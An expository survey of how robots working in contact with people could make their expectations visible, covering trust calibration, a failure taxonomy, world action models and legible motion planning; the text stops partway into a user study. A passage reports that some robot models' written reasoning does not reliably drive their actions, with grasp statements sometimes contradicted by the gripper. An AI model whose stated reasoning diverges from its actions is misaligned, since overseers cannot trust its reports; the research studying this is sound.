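# How robots can show their expectations to the people who work with them

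## Working in contact with a robot, and the ways its behaviour goes wrong

In physical human-robot collaboration, a person and a robot do one task in the same space, often touching each other or the same object. For example, a robot arm may hold a casing while a mechanic unscrews it, or a robot may take one end of a table while a person takes the other. Other examples are an exoskeleton, which is a powered frame that moves with the wearer's limbs, and an arm on a wheelchair that lifts a cup to its user's mouth. All of these robots act on expectations, which are internal estimates of what will happen or what the person wants, such as where a hand is heading or whether a grip will hold. The person usually can't see these estimates, so when one is wrong, they see only that the robot has done something odd.

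### From the fence to the shared bench

The traditional way to keep people safe from a robot is to isolate it in a safety zone. When a task requires contact, designers instead keep the robot's force within a safe range, as Farajtabar and Charbonneau (2024) explain in *The Path Towards Contact-Based Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They also distinguish collaboration from coexistence and cooperation. Robots that haul goods through a warehouse while people pack boxes coexist with them, and a person and a robot that take turns on the same item cooperate. In collaboration, they work on a shared goal at the same time.

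A worker at a repair bench, for example, takes broken pumps apart with the help of a robot arm bolted to the bench. Two parts lie a hand's width apart, and the arm fetches whichever one the job needs. It also loosens screws and carries things, either alone or with the worker holding the other end, and the worker can guide it by hand. This work involves every type of physical interaction that Farajtabar and Charbonneau list: direct touch when the worker guides the arm, indirect contact through a casing that both are carrying, and proximity without contact when the arm turns a screw a few centimetres from the worker's fingers.

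A limit on force addresses only part of what can go wrong when a person works in contact with a robot. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) expresses the limit as a margin, which is one minus the ratio of the actual contact force to the largest force the situation allows. If the arm presses on the worker's hand with 30 newtons and the limit is 100, the margin is 0.7 and the contact counts as safe. The margin does not reflect whether the worker saw the arm coming or was startled by it.

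Safety rules for contact work were updated in February 2025, when the revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, incorporated requirements for collaborative applications that had been in a separate document (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The American edition replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application" (van der Hoeven, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, 2025). The change makes sense, since the same arm can weld inside a cage one week and hand parts to a person the next. The part of the standard that deals with robot applications excludes medical robots, prosthetics, aids for disabled people and household products (ISO, 2025), so it covers a robot arm on a workbench but not one on a wheelchair.

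Many robots built for contact give way when someone pushes them. Kalinowska, Pilarski and Murphey (2022), in *Embodied Communication*, describe two long-standing methods. Under impedance control, the robot detects motion and responds with a force, as a spring does. Under admittance control, a sensor measures the person's push and the controller turns it into motion. Both methods use a fixed rule to link push and response, and the robot does no reasoning about the task. People can probably get used to a robot like that after pushing it around for a few minutes. The robot is harder to get used to when designers add a layer that guesses what the person wants, because its help then no longer depends on the push alone. Kalinowska and colleagues observe that communication in this field has mostly been one-way, with the robot inferring something about the person and telling them little in return.

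### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often the robot does its assigned job successfully. If the worker asks for the left part 100 times and gets it 95 times, the arm's reliability at that job is 95%. This figure doesn't measure how the 95 successes looked to the worker.

In *Trust in automation*, a review that robot researchers still rely on, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Suppose a worker steadies a casing with two fingers beside a screw while a robot arm lowers a powered screwdriver. The worker's confidence that the screwdriver will land on the screw is trust. The question of trust hardly arises with an arm sorting scrap across the room, because the worker doesn't depend on it for anything.

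Reliance is a matter of behaviour. A worker relies on the arm when they leave the screws to it and turn to the wiring, but not when they pick up a screwdriver instead. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A worker who trusts the arm completely may still undo a single screw by hand because calling the arm over takes longer. Lee and See list such effort, along with workload and lack of time, among the factors that can keep people's behaviour from matching their attitude. How often people use a robot is therefore at best a rough guide to how far they trust it.

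Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in each case. Suppose the arm almost never confuses the two parts but ruins one rusted screw in five. A worker with calibrated trust doesn't watch it fetch parts, but watches closely when it works on a rusted screw. A worker who trusts it moderately at everything may be right on average, but trusts it too little with parts and too much with rusted screws. Pagliarani and colleagues describe a more dangerous mistake, in which someone sees a robot grasp reliably and assumes it will also hand things over safely.

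People can cause problems by trusting automation too much or too little. Too much trust, usually called overtrust, leads to misuse. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust, usually called distrust, leads to disuse. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

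In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) consider trust justified only when the robot's capabilities meet the person's expectations and the robot communicates enough for the person to understand its behaviour. A good record of successes and failures is therefore not enough to calibrate trust. Pagliarani and colleagues show why communication matters too. An assistive arm can carry a cup without error and still not reveal whether it is about to hand the cup over or set it down. If it hesitates, the hesitation may mean caution, yielding, replanning or failure.

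### Four kinds of failure

*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) classifies the events that make people lose trust in a robot. The classification is based on who acted, whether the action was the intended one, and whether, in hindsight, it should have happened that way.

| Failure | Who acted | As intended? | Right in retrospect? | At the repair bench |
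|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Robot | Yes | No | The arm puts the screwdriver back in its rack after every screw, as programmed, and the worker keeps having to ask for it |
| System | Robot | No | No | The arm freezes halfway to a part because its software has crashed |
| Expectation | Robot | Yes | Yes | The arm backs off a seized screw to save the thread, and the worker expected it to keep turning |
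| User | Person | No | Depends on the cause | The worker leaves a toolbox in the arm's path |

An expectation failure occurs when a robot violates the user's expectations, not its own. It can be a failure of commission, where the robot does something the user didn't expect, or of omission, where it doesn't do something the user did expect. User failures, where the person makes the mistake, often result from a confusing design or a wrong expectation.

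Tolmeijer and colleagues tried the scheme on a mobile robot that spent just over a year in a care home, split into three periods. The robot gave out information and joined therapy sessions with no technician on site. The researchers scored each type of failure from 1 to 4 for both frequency and damage to trust, then multiplied the two scores. Software failures scored highest, with 9. The logs support their frequency score, since the robot had to ask for help with navigation 1,605 times, about once every seven interactions. Commission failures came second with 8, and were the only type to get the maximum score for damage.

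There is only thin evidence that a robot that works properly but surprises people harms trust more than one that breaks down. Only some of the paper's frequency scores come from logs. The paper describes the rest as informed guesses, and its damage scores are based on a qualitative reading of the deployment, including interviews on site. Its main example also fits its category badly. One participant thought the robot looked stupid because it would start talking to a wall. The cause was a misclassification, which looks more like a system failure by the paper's own table, since the robot wasn't built to talk to walls. The paper also ranks commission far above omission, which is hard to reconcile with a finding it cites from Malle and colleagues that people blame robots more for failing to act than for acting.

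The wall example shows a gap in the scheme. Robots that work in contact with people act on estimates, so a robot can work as its makers designed it to and still do the wrong thing because its best estimate is wrong. It isn't obvious which row of the table this belongs in.

### One motion, several explanations

Suppose the worker has asked for the left part. The arm starts towards it, slows halfway, then swings across and stops above the part on the right.

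A robot arm can end up over the wrong part for different reasons that can look the same to the worker. A worn joint sensor may have thrown off the arm's estimate of its own position, so that it hangs over the right-hand part while its controller registers the left-hand one. This is a system failure. In an expectation failure, the arm is working properly but the worker expected something else. For example, the worker may have expected a straight reach, but the arm's wrist camera couldn't tell the parts apart from the first angle, so the arm moved over for a better view before picking up the correct one. It should do the same next time. In a design failure, the programmers may have made the arm first check the part needed for the next step because they thought this would save time, but the check is a nuisance to everyone who uses the bench. The worker may also have steered the arm by accident,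 by resting an elbow on it, if the controller treated the weight as hand guidance.

The worker should respond differently in each case: shut the arm down, wait a moment, complain to the programmers, or move the elbow. Someone who shuts down a working arm that was only getting a better view loses its help. The worker may get hurt by waiting with their fingers on the casing of an arm that has a bad sensor.

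These cases look alike from the outside, but a worker could tell most of them apart by seeing the estimate the arm was acting on. If a screen showed that the target was still the left-hand part and that the arm hadn't yet identified it, the worker would know to wait. If the screen showed "left part reached" while the gripper hung over the right-hand part, the worker would know something was wrong, even though the robot's software had registered no error. A light that came on during hand guidance would let the worker recognise the case involving the elbow.

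A design failure is harder to catch this way. It differs from an expectation failure only in whether the arm ought to behave as it does, and seeing the robot's estimates can't settle that question. Tolmeijer and colleagues link the two failures in an example where a robot receives a destination and starts turning on the spot to work out its position with a laser rangefinder, while the user expects it to set off. The turn is correct, but they suspect a design failure behind it, because the robot doesn't properly explain what it is doing. By that reasoning, failing to show a sound expectation can itself be a design failure.

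There is some sign that workers notice when a robot doesn't show what it expects. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a study of industrial robots by Nordqvist and Lindblom, in which participants were confident in the robot at first but doubted their own ability to work with it, because they couldn't predict its intentions and instructions. Much of the trouble came from the particular interface, so the study doesn't show how common this is.

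### Observable, predictable, directable

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) base their account of human-machine teams on how people work together. Teammates need to predict one another and redirect one another as conditions change, and a machine that joins them has to make its status and intentions obvious. Highly automated flight systems often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and colleagues also describe automation that compensates for ice on a wing without any outward sign until it nears the limit of what it can do, so the crew takes over late and unprepared. A robot arm at a workbench would create a similar problem if it kept adding torque to a seized screw, without any outward sign, until the head sheared off.

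*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) bases its design method on the requirements of observability, predictability and directability. Observability means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to others. Without it, the worker can't tell whether the robot has a bad sensor or is taking a second look. Predictability means that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. It is lacking, whatever the cause, when the arm swings over the right-hand part while the worker is already reaching for it. (Johnson and colleagues also count the ability to infer a goal from a motion as predictability, while other researchers treat it separately as legibility.) Directability is the ability to direct others and to take direction from them, through an order or something as slight as a warning. At the bench, the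 worker uses it to send the arm back to the left-hand part with a push or a word. This raises the question of arbitration, which is how much the push should count against the robot's own decision.

These requirements apply in both directions, so the arm also has to detect what the worker is doing. A robot can meet one requirement while missing another. An arm that repeats the same loop all day is predictable, but that helps little if the worker can't stop it. A worker who can redirect the arm but can't see its target will sometimes push it away just as it is about to pick up the correct part.

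Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide enough of this to support the joint work, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The arm that stopped over the wrong part would probably only need to show its target and whether it is treating a touch as guidance. A live feed of joint torques would not help someone holding a pump in both hands.

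## What a robot expects and whether it can be read out

A screen can show the arm's target only if something in the robot's software corresponds to that target. In some robots, a variable holds the name or position of the chosen part, and the display only has to copy it. Other robots use one large neural network to turn camera images into motion, and no single number in the network stands for "left part". Whether a person can see an expectation therefore depends on which expectation it is and how the robot computes it.

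### Five kinds of expectation

The word "expectation" can refer to at least five quantities. Each has its own prediction error, the difference between what the robot expected and what it then observed.

A belief over goals is a list of the things the person might want, with a probability for each. Suppose the worker at the repair bench hasn't said whether they need the left or the right part, so the arm starts with 50% on each. Then the worker's hand drifts left. If that movement is four times as likely from someone who wants the left part as from someone who wants the right, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the left part to 80%. A common measure of the error in such a prediction, called surprise, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is 0.3 bits if the worker picks up the left part and 2.3 bits if they pick up the right part, which the arm had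 given only 20%. Some controllers use such beliefs to decide how much to help.

A planned motion is a trajectory, a list of joint or gripper positions with a time for each. Its prediction error at any moment is the distance between the gripper's planned position and its position as measured by the joint sensors. If the gripper should be above the left part after two seconds and is still 3 cm short, someone's elbow may be resting on the robot's arm.

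The robot may also predict its next sensor readings, either as a single number or as an image. As the arm lowers the powered screwdriver, the robot may predict a force of 2 newtons at the wrist but measure 9. The 7-newton error suggests the tip has missed the screw and hit the casing. If the prediction is a camera image, the software compares it with the real one. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) does this with recorded robot data. It generates several possible futures from the same starting point and scores each of them when the real frames are available.

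A robot's estimate of its own success is a single probability, such as an 80% chance that its arm will remove a rusted screw whole. The estimate is about one particular screw, unlike reliability, which describes the arm's record at the job. One ruined screw doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but if the arm gives 80% to each of a hundred screws and only 55 come out whole, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

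A learned objective is a set of weights that fix how much each feature of a motion counts. Suppose the arm can fetch a part by a route that takes 2 seconds and passes 5 cm from the worker's hand, or by one that takes 3 seconds and stays 20 cm away. Each second adds 1 point to a route's score, each centimetre closer than 20 adds a penalty, and the arm picks the route with the lower score. With a penalty of 0.02 points, the short route scores 2.3 and the long one 3, so the arm takes the short route. With a penalty of 0.1, the short route scores 3.5, so the arm takes the long one. Robots can learn such weights from demonstrations or from people's pushes. No sensor measures what the worker wants, so an error in the weights shows up only when the worker keeps pushing the arm towards a different route from the one it picks.

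One of these expectations can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose the arm stops over the right-hand part because its estimate of what the worker wants is wrong. It may still have followed its plan to the millimetre, received exactly the camera image it predicted, and estimated a 95% chance of a good grasp. A screen that showed the path or the success estimate would look reassuring. Tolmeijer and colleagues' table of failures has no clear row for this case, in which a robot works as designed but acts on a wrong estimate.

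### Planners and learned policies

A conventional planner keeps these quantities apart. One module estimates where the parts are, another updates the belief over goals, and a third searches for the path with the best score. Engineers can print any of these values while the robot runs. The path they see is the one the controller uses to move the arm, because the controller has no other path to follow. It may still be a bad path, for example if a joint sensor is worn.

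Vision-language-action models don't use the separate modules. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines them as systems that take camera images and instructions in ordinary language and directly generate control commands. The definition excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. RT-1, an early example, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a model that had already learned from images and text on the internet, and starting from such a model has since become the standard approach.

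A model of this kind still produces one explicit expectation, a short planned motion. Many of these models output it as a "chunk" of commands. A display could draw the chunk as a line in space to show that the gripper is about to move left. It couldn't show which part the gripper is heading for or how likely the grasp is to work, because the network has no separate variable for either.

Researchers can sometimes recover such information with a probe, a small network trained to reconstruct some quantity from the large network's internal activity. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applies probes to several frozen policies (a policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does) and reconstructs the camera image 16 steps ahead. It uses the probes only for analysis. They can't show whether a policy uses the information they recover, since a network can carry information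 that never affects its output.

### How a world action model works

World action models predict images of the future as well as commands. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes them from world models, which predict what will happen if the robot takes a given action but don't choose the action. Many of the 2026 systems start from a video generator, because there is far more video than there are recordings of robots.

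In the cascaded design, also called imagine-then-execute, the video comes first:

1. An encoder compresses the current camera image and converts the instruction, such as "fetch the left part", into numbers.
2. The video model fills the places of the future frames with random noise. Over several passes it removes the noise, guided by the current image and the instruction, until it has a short video of, say, the gripper closing on the left part.
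3. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, takes the current image and the generated future and computes commands that lead from one to the other.
4. The arm carries out some or all of those commands, takes a new picture and starts again.

In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) write this as p(a | o, l) = ∫ p(v | o, l) p(a | o, l, v) dv, where o is the current image, l the instruction, v the future video and a the commands. The probability of a set of commands is its average probability across possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is. In practice, a robot usually generates one future and acts on it.

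The video model learns to remove noise from recordings in which the future is known. Training software blends the recorded future y with random noise ε to get (1 − t)y + tε, with t picked at random between 0 and 1. The model learns to predict ε − y, the direction from the clean frames towards the noise. At run time, the model starts from pure noise and follows that direction backwards.

The joint design puts noisy frames and noisy commands into one process and cleans up both together. On each pass, the part of the network that works on the commands can draw on the half-finished video. Video and commands are finished at the same moment, so the commands never follow a completed video. In a cascaded system, the video comes before the motion, and Zhang and colleagues warn that errors in it can carry over into the commands. This is a weakness for control, but the video's influence on the commands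 is also what would make it worth showing to someone watching a screen. In a joint system, the same process produces both the video and the motion.

### What the predicted future adds

Predicting video might help a robot by teaching its network useful things during training, or by supplying foresight while the robot works. To separate these effects, Yuan and colleagues built four versions of one system. Two generated the future at run time, one in the cascaded way and one jointly. A third learned to predict video in training but skipped this step at run time, and the fourth never learned it. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, the version that skipped the step succeeded 91.8% of the time, slightly more than either version that generated a future. The version that never learned to predict video succeeded 83.8% of the time. These results suggest that the benefit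 comes from the training.

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison on less familiar tasks and got a different result. It trained one pair of policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and another on DROID, a large collection of demonstrations by real robots.

| Test | Success with a generated future | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, familiar tasks (Yuan and colleagues) | 91.3% cascaded, 90.6% joint | 91.8% |
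| LIBERO, familiar tasks (Kapoor and colleagues) | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO with altered objects, positions or instructions (same study) | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| Tasks absent from DROID, simulated (same study) | 96.7% | 9.2% |
| Tasks absent from DROID, real robot (same study) | 80.0% | 13.3% |

In one of the real tasks, the robot had to put three blocks in a bowl. Without a generated future, it placed at least one block in 80% of trials but never all three. It also sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

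The DROID gap is probably larger than the typical benefit. A policy that scores zero on two of three simulated tasks may have learned badly from DROID for reasons other than the missing future, and the same two designs differ by only 3 points on the altered LIBERO tasks. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found a benefit in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, which compared matched policies that differed in whether the commands could draw on the generated video. Access to the video raised success by about 15% under changed conditions but lowered it by 2 to 4% on a familiar benchmark.

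*ForeAct* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to draw a single picture of how the scene should look partway through the current step, and gives it to an existing vision-language-action model as an extra input. Across 11 real multi-step tasks, this raised the model's success rate from 46.5% to 87.4%, while written descriptions of each step raised it only to 57.1%. A worker could understand such a picture at a glance, unlike most of what goes on inside these networks.

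The benefit also depends on the stage of the task. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials of five real tasks, including handing over a plate. When they prevented the robot's commands from using the predicted future, a larger share of the failures came while the robot was searching for an object or approaching it. With the prediction available, a larger share came during contact. These shares don't show how often each stage went wrong. The researchers also disturbed parts of the prediction and found that grasping and placing depended most on the frames just ahead, while the approach depended more on later ones. *Utility-WAM* (2026) reduces the influence of the predicted future during precise subtasks, where a flawed prediction can do harm. This is awkward for a robot that works in contact with a person, because a long prediction seems to influence the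 robot least when the gripper and the worker's fingers are on the same part.

### Futures that never become pictures

Generating video takes time, but several groups have found ways to get most of the benefit without it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Foresight Without Seeing* that a video model has already computed a lot about the future before it produces any clean frame. Their system fills the future frames with noise, runs the video model over them once, and passes the model's hidden state to the network that produces the commands. On another altered version of LIBERO, this raised success from 53.6% to 58.5%. When they also trained the hidden state to capture the changes that a robot's actions cause, success reached 76.7%. A slimmed-down version takes 89 milliseconds per decision, compared with 556 for Fast-WAM on the same hardware.

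Kapoor and colleagues' own system also uses a single pass, and nearly matches the cascaded design's success with about a sixth of the delay. In *LiLa-WAM*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2026) predict the future as a compact code. They use a decoder to interpret the code during training, then discard the decoder. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) likewise drops the part that predicts video and keeps only a compressed description of the intended change.

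All of these robots act on a prediction, but they don't produce a picture of it. Zhang and colleagues note in their tutorial that hidden features are harder to inspect than a visual plan. Designing for speed therefore makes the predictions harder to display. Someone could fit a probe or keep a decoder running to give the worker a picture, but the robot's motion wouldn't depend on that picture.

*AIM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fast-growing field doesn't have to go this way. Its model predicts future frames and a map that highlights where in the image the robot should touch something. The network that produces the commands gets information about the predicted future only through the map. The system succeeded on 94.0% of RoboTwin trials in the easier setting, so this restriction doesn't seem to have reduced its success much. At the repair bench, such a map could appear as a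 bright patch on the left-hand part. But the command network also receives the current camera image, so it could in principle find the part without the map.

### Whether the picture drives the motion

A picture that matches the motion may still have no influence on it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give a stricter criterion for written reasoning that applies equally well to images. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the policy arrives at its action. Faithfulness is tested by intervening on the reasoning. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in a driving model's reasoning, the car should turn right, even though the camera image still favours going straight. Agreement between reasoning and action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a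 policy can produce matching text while computing the action in another way.

Tang and colleagues took two policies whose commands could draw on generated video of the future and altered the video frames while the policies ran. Mixing in noise at a strength of 0.5, the highest they tested, changed the predicted commands by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Swapping the order of the two future frames cut success by 6 to 11% on familiar tasks and by 24 to 32% under changed conditions.

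So the generated future does affect the motion, but mostly through its order in time. This is a problem for a display, because a worker would look at the content to see which part is in the gripper and where it is going. The experiment leaves some doubt, though, because half-strength noise degrades a picture without replacing it, and the policy may still get what it needs from what is left. A better test would be to swap in a clear video of the gripper taking the right-hand part and check whether the arm moves to the right. Neither of Tang and colleagues' two interventions does this.

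Another result suggests that content matters somewhat. *Z-sight* (2026) replaced the features of the future with features of the present frame in a humanoid robot's policy, keeping everything else fixed, and the error in the robot's commands rose by 28.3%. The two findings may be compatible, because noise leaves the overall change between now and later roughly intact, while a copy of the present removes that change and a reversal flips its direction. If this is right, the commands depend on the direction of change in the picture and much less on the picture's details.

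### Whether written reasoning drives the motion

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences before they act, such as "the gripper is above the pot, now grasp it". This text is even easier to show than video, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. In an early test, *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the model act after only part of its reasoning and measures how far the action differs from the one it produces after its full reasoning. A large difference suggests that the later text affects the action.

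The text can also be right when the motion is wrong. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that their model's written plans were 100% accurate on one set of familiar tasks, and that most failures came from motions that didn't carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. To make the motion follow the text, they sampled several sequences of commands, simulated each one, and had a separate model choose the one whose outcome best matched the plan. Success rose by 8% even on familiar tasks, but the method requires simulating every candidate before the robot acts.

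Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. They studied DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms that writes new reasoning before every ten steps of motion. Whenever the reasoning stated an intention to grasp or release something, they checked whether the gripper's fingers moved more than 2 mm over those ten steps. The fingers moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and didn't detectably move the other 76.1% of the time. When the reasoning called for a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

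The 76.1% is probably less bad than it looks, because a model may write "pick up the bowl" while the arm is still on its way, before the fingers need to move. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain this way.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text and let the simulated robot carry on, over the same 100 episodes each time. It succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. When they reversed the stated actions, so that "grasp" became "release", it also succeeded in 91%. With 100 episodes, these differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that reasoning hurts performance, but the results do make a large benefit unlikely. Removing the text changed the gripper command in 18.6% of the chunks, but the changes had no clear relation to the text's content.

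In the same study, a driving model called Alpamayo 1.5 behaved quite differently. In one scene it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning referred to the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers substituted text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed. They also built a monitor that detects reasoning likely to be wrong and steers the model towards better text. On difficult scenes this more than doubled the number of statements about braking, and the car braked more after them. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% of runs. The same technique corrected many of DeepThinkVLA's mistaken statements about what it was holding, but that model's success rate stayed at about 78%.

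Foutter and colleagues had found only a weak link between reasoning and driving in the Alpamayo family. They compared 200 pairs of responses from before and after a round of training and found that the planned paths often improved even where the reasoning hadn't. The two findings are compatible, since text can influence a car's path without being why training improved it.

A robot's written reasoning can therefore control its motion, but this has to be checked for each model. Someone at the bench who reads "releasing the casing" cannot tell whether the arm is more like Alpamayo or more like DeepThinkVLA. This also limits how far people can correct a robot by editing its reasoning.

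### Predicted video as a forecast

A predicted video could help a supervisor even if it doesn't drive the robot's motion, provided it forecasts the outcome correctly. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) compared a policy built on a general video-and-action model with one built on the same model after further training on 20 families of robots. The second policy predicted unseen frames of RoboTwin tasks more accurately and succeeded 5.4% more often. However, a supervisor would need the video to show a failure coming, and better forecasts on average don't guarantee that.

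A video can also look convincing but be wrong. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine general-purpose video generators on pairs of scenes that differed by one physical change. Some generators produced nearly the same video for both scenes, even when the change should have altered the outcome. A robot built on such a generator might show a video of its gripper lifting a pump that the worker has just clamped to the bench.

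None of these studies tested whether people supervise a robot better when they can see its predicted video. They therefore don't show whether a worker would notice a coming failure in the predicted frames and step in, or how often a convincing but wrong prediction would lead the worker to let the arm continue.

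## Predictable motion and legible motion

A worker is more likely to notice an arm moving over the bench than a message on a screen, and the arm's motion is what the robot is actually doing. Motion is also sometimes the only way a robot can communicate, as *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) notes of industrial arms. Most planners, however, produce functional motion, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but informs an onlooker only by chance.

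### Two inferences in opposite directions

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the motion so far.

Whether predictability or legibility matters more depends on what the worker already knows. A worker who has asked the arm for the right-hand part knows its goal, and needs to predict its path to keep a hand out of the way. If the arm chooses the parts itself, the worker has to infer which one it is reaching for before picking up the matching bolts.

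Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) take both inferences from psychology in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Someone who sees a friend pour beans into a grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, while someone who already knows the friend wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. Handwriting shows how legibility and predictability differ. People try to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened someone's diary would expect quick, everyday handwriting.

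Motion that people expect also shows them the robot's goal when only one goal could explain it. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, express the difference between predictable and legible motion in terms of probability. Predictable motion maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal, while legible motion maximises P(goal | path). The same path does both if a robot with any other goal would be very unlikely to take it. When two parts lie close together, the efficient path to one is nearly the efficient path to the other, so a path can be predictable without making clear which part the robot is reaching for.

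### The formalism, with an example

Both properties require a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer assigns every path a cost, C, and expects the robot to keep it low. If people expect the gripper to go directly to its target, C can be the length of the path. A path's predictability score is exp(−C), so the path with the lowest cost scores highest, and the score falls exponentially as C increases.

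For legibility, the planner needs the probability of each goal given the path so far. Bayes' rule turns this into a question about how likely the path so far would be if the robot were heading for that goal. Dragan and Srinivasa take this to be the share of all paths to the goal that begin in the same way, with each path weighted by exp(−C). Adding up every possible path is impractical, so they approximate each sum using only its cheapest path. The result is

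P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here S is the start, Q is the gripper's current position, C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of any path from Q to the goal G, P(G) is the probability of G before the motion is observed, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of Q with the cost of going to G directly. The bigger the detour, the less likely the robot is to be going to G.

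Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0), part A is on the left at (−1, 4), and part B is on the right at (1, 4). The cost is path length, the worker considers both parts equally likely, and the arm is reaching for B. Halfway along the straight path to B, the gripper is at (0.5, 2). It has travelled 2.06 units and B is another 2.06 away, so the detour for B is zero. A is 2.50 away, so going there would make the whole trip 4.56 units instead of the direct 4.12, a detour of 0.44. The probability of B is therefore 1/(1 + e^−0.44), or about 0.61.

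If the path instead bows out to the right, through (1, 2), the detour at that point is 0.11 for B and 0.94 for A, so the probability of B is 1/(1 + e^−0.83), or about 0.70. The whole path is less than 3% longer than the straight one, but its predictability score is 11% lower.

The legibility score averages the probability of the actual goal G* over the whole motion:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

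The weight f(t) gives the early part of the motion more influence. It can be the time remaining. With that weight and a constant speed, three paths to B compare as follows.

| Path to B | Length | Probability of B on reaching the midpoint | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Through (1, 2) | 4.24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Through (3, 2) | 6.43 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

To find a legible path, the planner starts from the most efficient one and repeatedly shifts it in whatever direction raises the score. The resulting motion is exaggerated, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate. Animators have long used exaggeration to make a character's intention clear.

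The last row of the table shows a problem with this. By the formula, the path through (3, 2) is the best of the three, but it is 56% longer than necessary and swings well wide of both parts. A worker watching it would probably wonder whether the arm was going for either of them. The formula can't represent that doubt because it includes only goals A and B. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with their own cost, which adds up squared speed over the motion, the planner can keep improving the score between two goals while making the path arbitrarily unpredictable.

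Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore limit the cost to C(path) ≤ β and look for the most legible path within that limit. They call the permitted region a trust region, meaning that one can trust the model of the observer there. With β at 4.5 in the example, the planner may use the path through (1, 2) but not the one through (3, 2).

The formalism gives sensible results in some harder cases. With three parts in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a curve to either side would suggest the part on that side. Short reaches are harder to make legible than long ones. Halving every distance in the example lowers the probability of B halfway along the straight path from 0.61 to 0.55. Obstacles are a greater concern, as Dragan and Srinivasa show with a case in which the planner moves the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect,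 because moving to that side makes the goal clearer. If the obstacle is the worker's hand, the designer would need a separate limit on how close the robot can get.

A legible path also reveals only the goal. If the arm is wrongly heading for the right-hand part, the worker can see this early enough to correct it, but can't tell why the arm chose that part or how likely the grasp is to succeed. A planner also needs an explicit goal to compute the legibility score, and many vision-language-action models don't have one.

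### Do people see the difference?

In the first of two studies from 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether a path that the formula scored as more legible but less predictable would also seem that way to people. They recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of the frame reached for one of two objects standing close together. Each of the three had one path that scored higher for predictability and one that scored higher for legibility.

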